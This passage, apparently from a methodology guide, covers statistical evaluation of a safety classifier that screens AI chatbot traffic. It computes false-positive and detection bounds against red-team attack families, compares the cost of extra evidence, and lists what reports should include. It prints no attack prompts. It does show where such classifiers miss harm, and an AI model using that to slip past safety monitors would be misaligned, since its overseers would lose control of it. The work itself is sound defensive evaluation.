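We fixed the threshold before the test. On our general chatbot, the classifier flagged 15 of 300,000 exchanges labelled harmless, each from a different user. Two reviewers judged six of the 15 to be harmful. The 95% upper bound on the false positive rate is 0.77 in 10,000 with the original labels and 0.52 in 10,000 with those six corrected. On our chemistry assistant, the classifier flagged 50 of 100,000 exchanges labelled harmless, which exceeds our limit of one in 10,000. The classifier caught 172 of 200 harmful test cases, which red teamers wrote in 20 attack families. Allowing for similarity within families, the 95% lower bound on the detection rate is 76%. This bound applies to attack families like the ones we tested. We have not measured the share of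 harm that the classifier catches in real use.

The company can reword its claim to "at least 75%" without more evidence, and that may be good enough for some purposes. If it needs to claim 80%, it has to collect more evidence.

### The cheapest repair

Suppose developing a new attack family costs $1,000 in expert time, plus $50 for each case. The table shows what three purchases would achieve if the measured rates stayed the same:

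| Purchase | Cost | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 more harmless exchanges | Mostly computing time | False positive bound falls from 0.77 to 0.68 in 10,000, detection bound stays at 76% |
| 200 more cases from the same families | $10,000 | Effective sample size rises from 54 to 60, detection bound stays at about 76% |
| 30 new families of ten cases | $45,000 | Effective sample size rises to 135, detection bound rises to just above 80% |

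Of the three kinds of extra data, only new families would provide the evidence the claim needs. More cases from the old families wouldn't be enough, because with a correlation of 0.3 between cases in the same family, 20 families can never be worth more than 67 independent cases, however many variations the red teamers write. More harmless data doesn't help measure detection.

But buying 30 families would be a gamble. The detection rate would have to stay at 86% or higher, so if the true rate is 86%, the company has only about an even chance of passing. It has also already seen the results, and adding cases to a failed test until it passes would invalidate the 95% confidence. A safer plan is to use the original 20 families for development and test on new ones.

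The corrected labels make this plan much easier to carry out, because they show that the company can lower the threshold and still be likely to pass its harmless test. That test allows 20 false alarms, and only nine of the 15 apparent false alarms were real. Suppose, as in earlier examples, that each extra percentage point of detection efficiency reduces the rejection by about 10%. Raising the efficiency from 86% to 90% would then increase the expected number of false alarms from nine to about 13. On a fresh sample of 300,000, the classifier would have about a 97% chance of staying within the limit. Without the rereading, the company would expect about 22 false alarms and only a 35% chance of passing.

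At a true efficiency of 90%, a test with an effective sample size of 100 passes 88% of the time. At 86%, it would take an effective size of about 250 to have even an 80% chance. The most economical number of cases per family is

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{C_F}{C_c}\times\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}},$$

where $C_F$ is the cost of developing a family, $C_c$ is the cost of a case and $\rho$ is the correlation within families. Here it is about seven. Seven cases from one family are worth 2.5 independent ones, so the company would need 40 new families at a cost of $54,000. If it kept the old threshold, it would need 100 families, which would cost $135,000.

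The company should therefore reread the flagged exchanges first, then lower the threshold and buy new families. It also has to repeat the harmless test at the new threshold, but this costs little. The main risk is that the original families only roughly estimate the efficiency. If the lower threshold still catches only 86% of harm, the new detection test has a 46% chance of passing.

None of this helps with the chemistry assistant. If the same trade-off held there, a threshold strict enough to cut false alarms tenfold would lower detection efficiency by about 23 percentage points. The company would do better to improve the classifier on chemistry questions or leave that product out of the claim.

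### What a report must state

Medicine and biometrics both have reporting standards that fit this kind of test. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that every study of a medical test's accuracy should include. ISO/IEC has a similar list for biometrics. The table combines the items that matter most for a rare-harm classifier.

| The report should state | In the worked case |
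|---|---|
| Counts as well as rates | 15 of 300,000, 50 of 100,000 and 172 of 200 |
| The source of the cases, and any exclusions | User traffic from two products, attacks by red teamers, no exclusions |
| How independent the cases are | One exchange per user on the general chatbot, 20 attack families of ten with a correlation of 0.3 |
| How the company set the threshold | On separate examples, before the test |
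| Who labelled the cases and how well they agreed | Two independent reviewers for the flagged exchanges on the general chatbot, who agreed on 13 of 15 |
| The planned size and pass marks | At most 20 false alarms in 300,000 and 30 misses in 200 |
| Bounds and how the company calculated them | One-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson bounds, with the effective sample size for detection |

Reporting counts lets readers calculate their own bounds. The FDA asks for results as both fractions and percentages, with the full table of test results against true conditions. It also asks for the numbers of cases planned, tested, analysed and omitted.

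Bossuyt and colleagues ask whether participants formed a consecutive, random or convenience series. The red-team attacks used as cases are a convenience series, which is one reason the reworded claim doesn't extend to all real harm. ISO/IEC require separate results for synthetic data because a test built from synthetic data may favor systems that model the data in a similar way.

A report should say whether the threshold was fixed before the test or chosen after looking at the results, as Bossuyt and colleagues require. The FIDO Alliance makes vendors use one fixed threshold for both error rates. Otherwise, a vendor could report its detection efficiency at a low threshold and its false positive rate at a high one.

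Bossuyt and colleagues also ask whether the people who determined the true condition knew the test's result. Agreement between raters needs careful reporting too, because the two reviewers agreed on 313 of the 315 exchanges (99.4%) but on only 87% of the flagged ones, where the judgment was difficult. If the labels come from an imperfect source, such as an LLM judge, the FDA's advice implies that the report should describe its results as agreement with that source rather than as detection efficiency.

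The standards differ on uncertainty. ISO/IEC requires testers to estimate it but makes reporting it optional, which is too lenient when a claim depends on 15 false alarms. The FDA recommends two-sided 95% intervals, which would raise the upper limit for the general chatbot from 0.77 to 0.82 in 10,000.

A checklist helps only if people follow it. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* examined 74 studies of bedside ultrasound and found that the studies reported an average of 19.7 of the checklist's 30 items. Only five stated in their methods sections that they had followed STARD.

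A safety report that describes in detail the attacks that got through could help an attacker. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous AI capabilities, recommends leaving sensitive details out of the public report, giving them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and including a statement from that party in the public report. In the worked case, the company could publish the number of misses in each family under a neutral code and let the third party check the prompts and labels.
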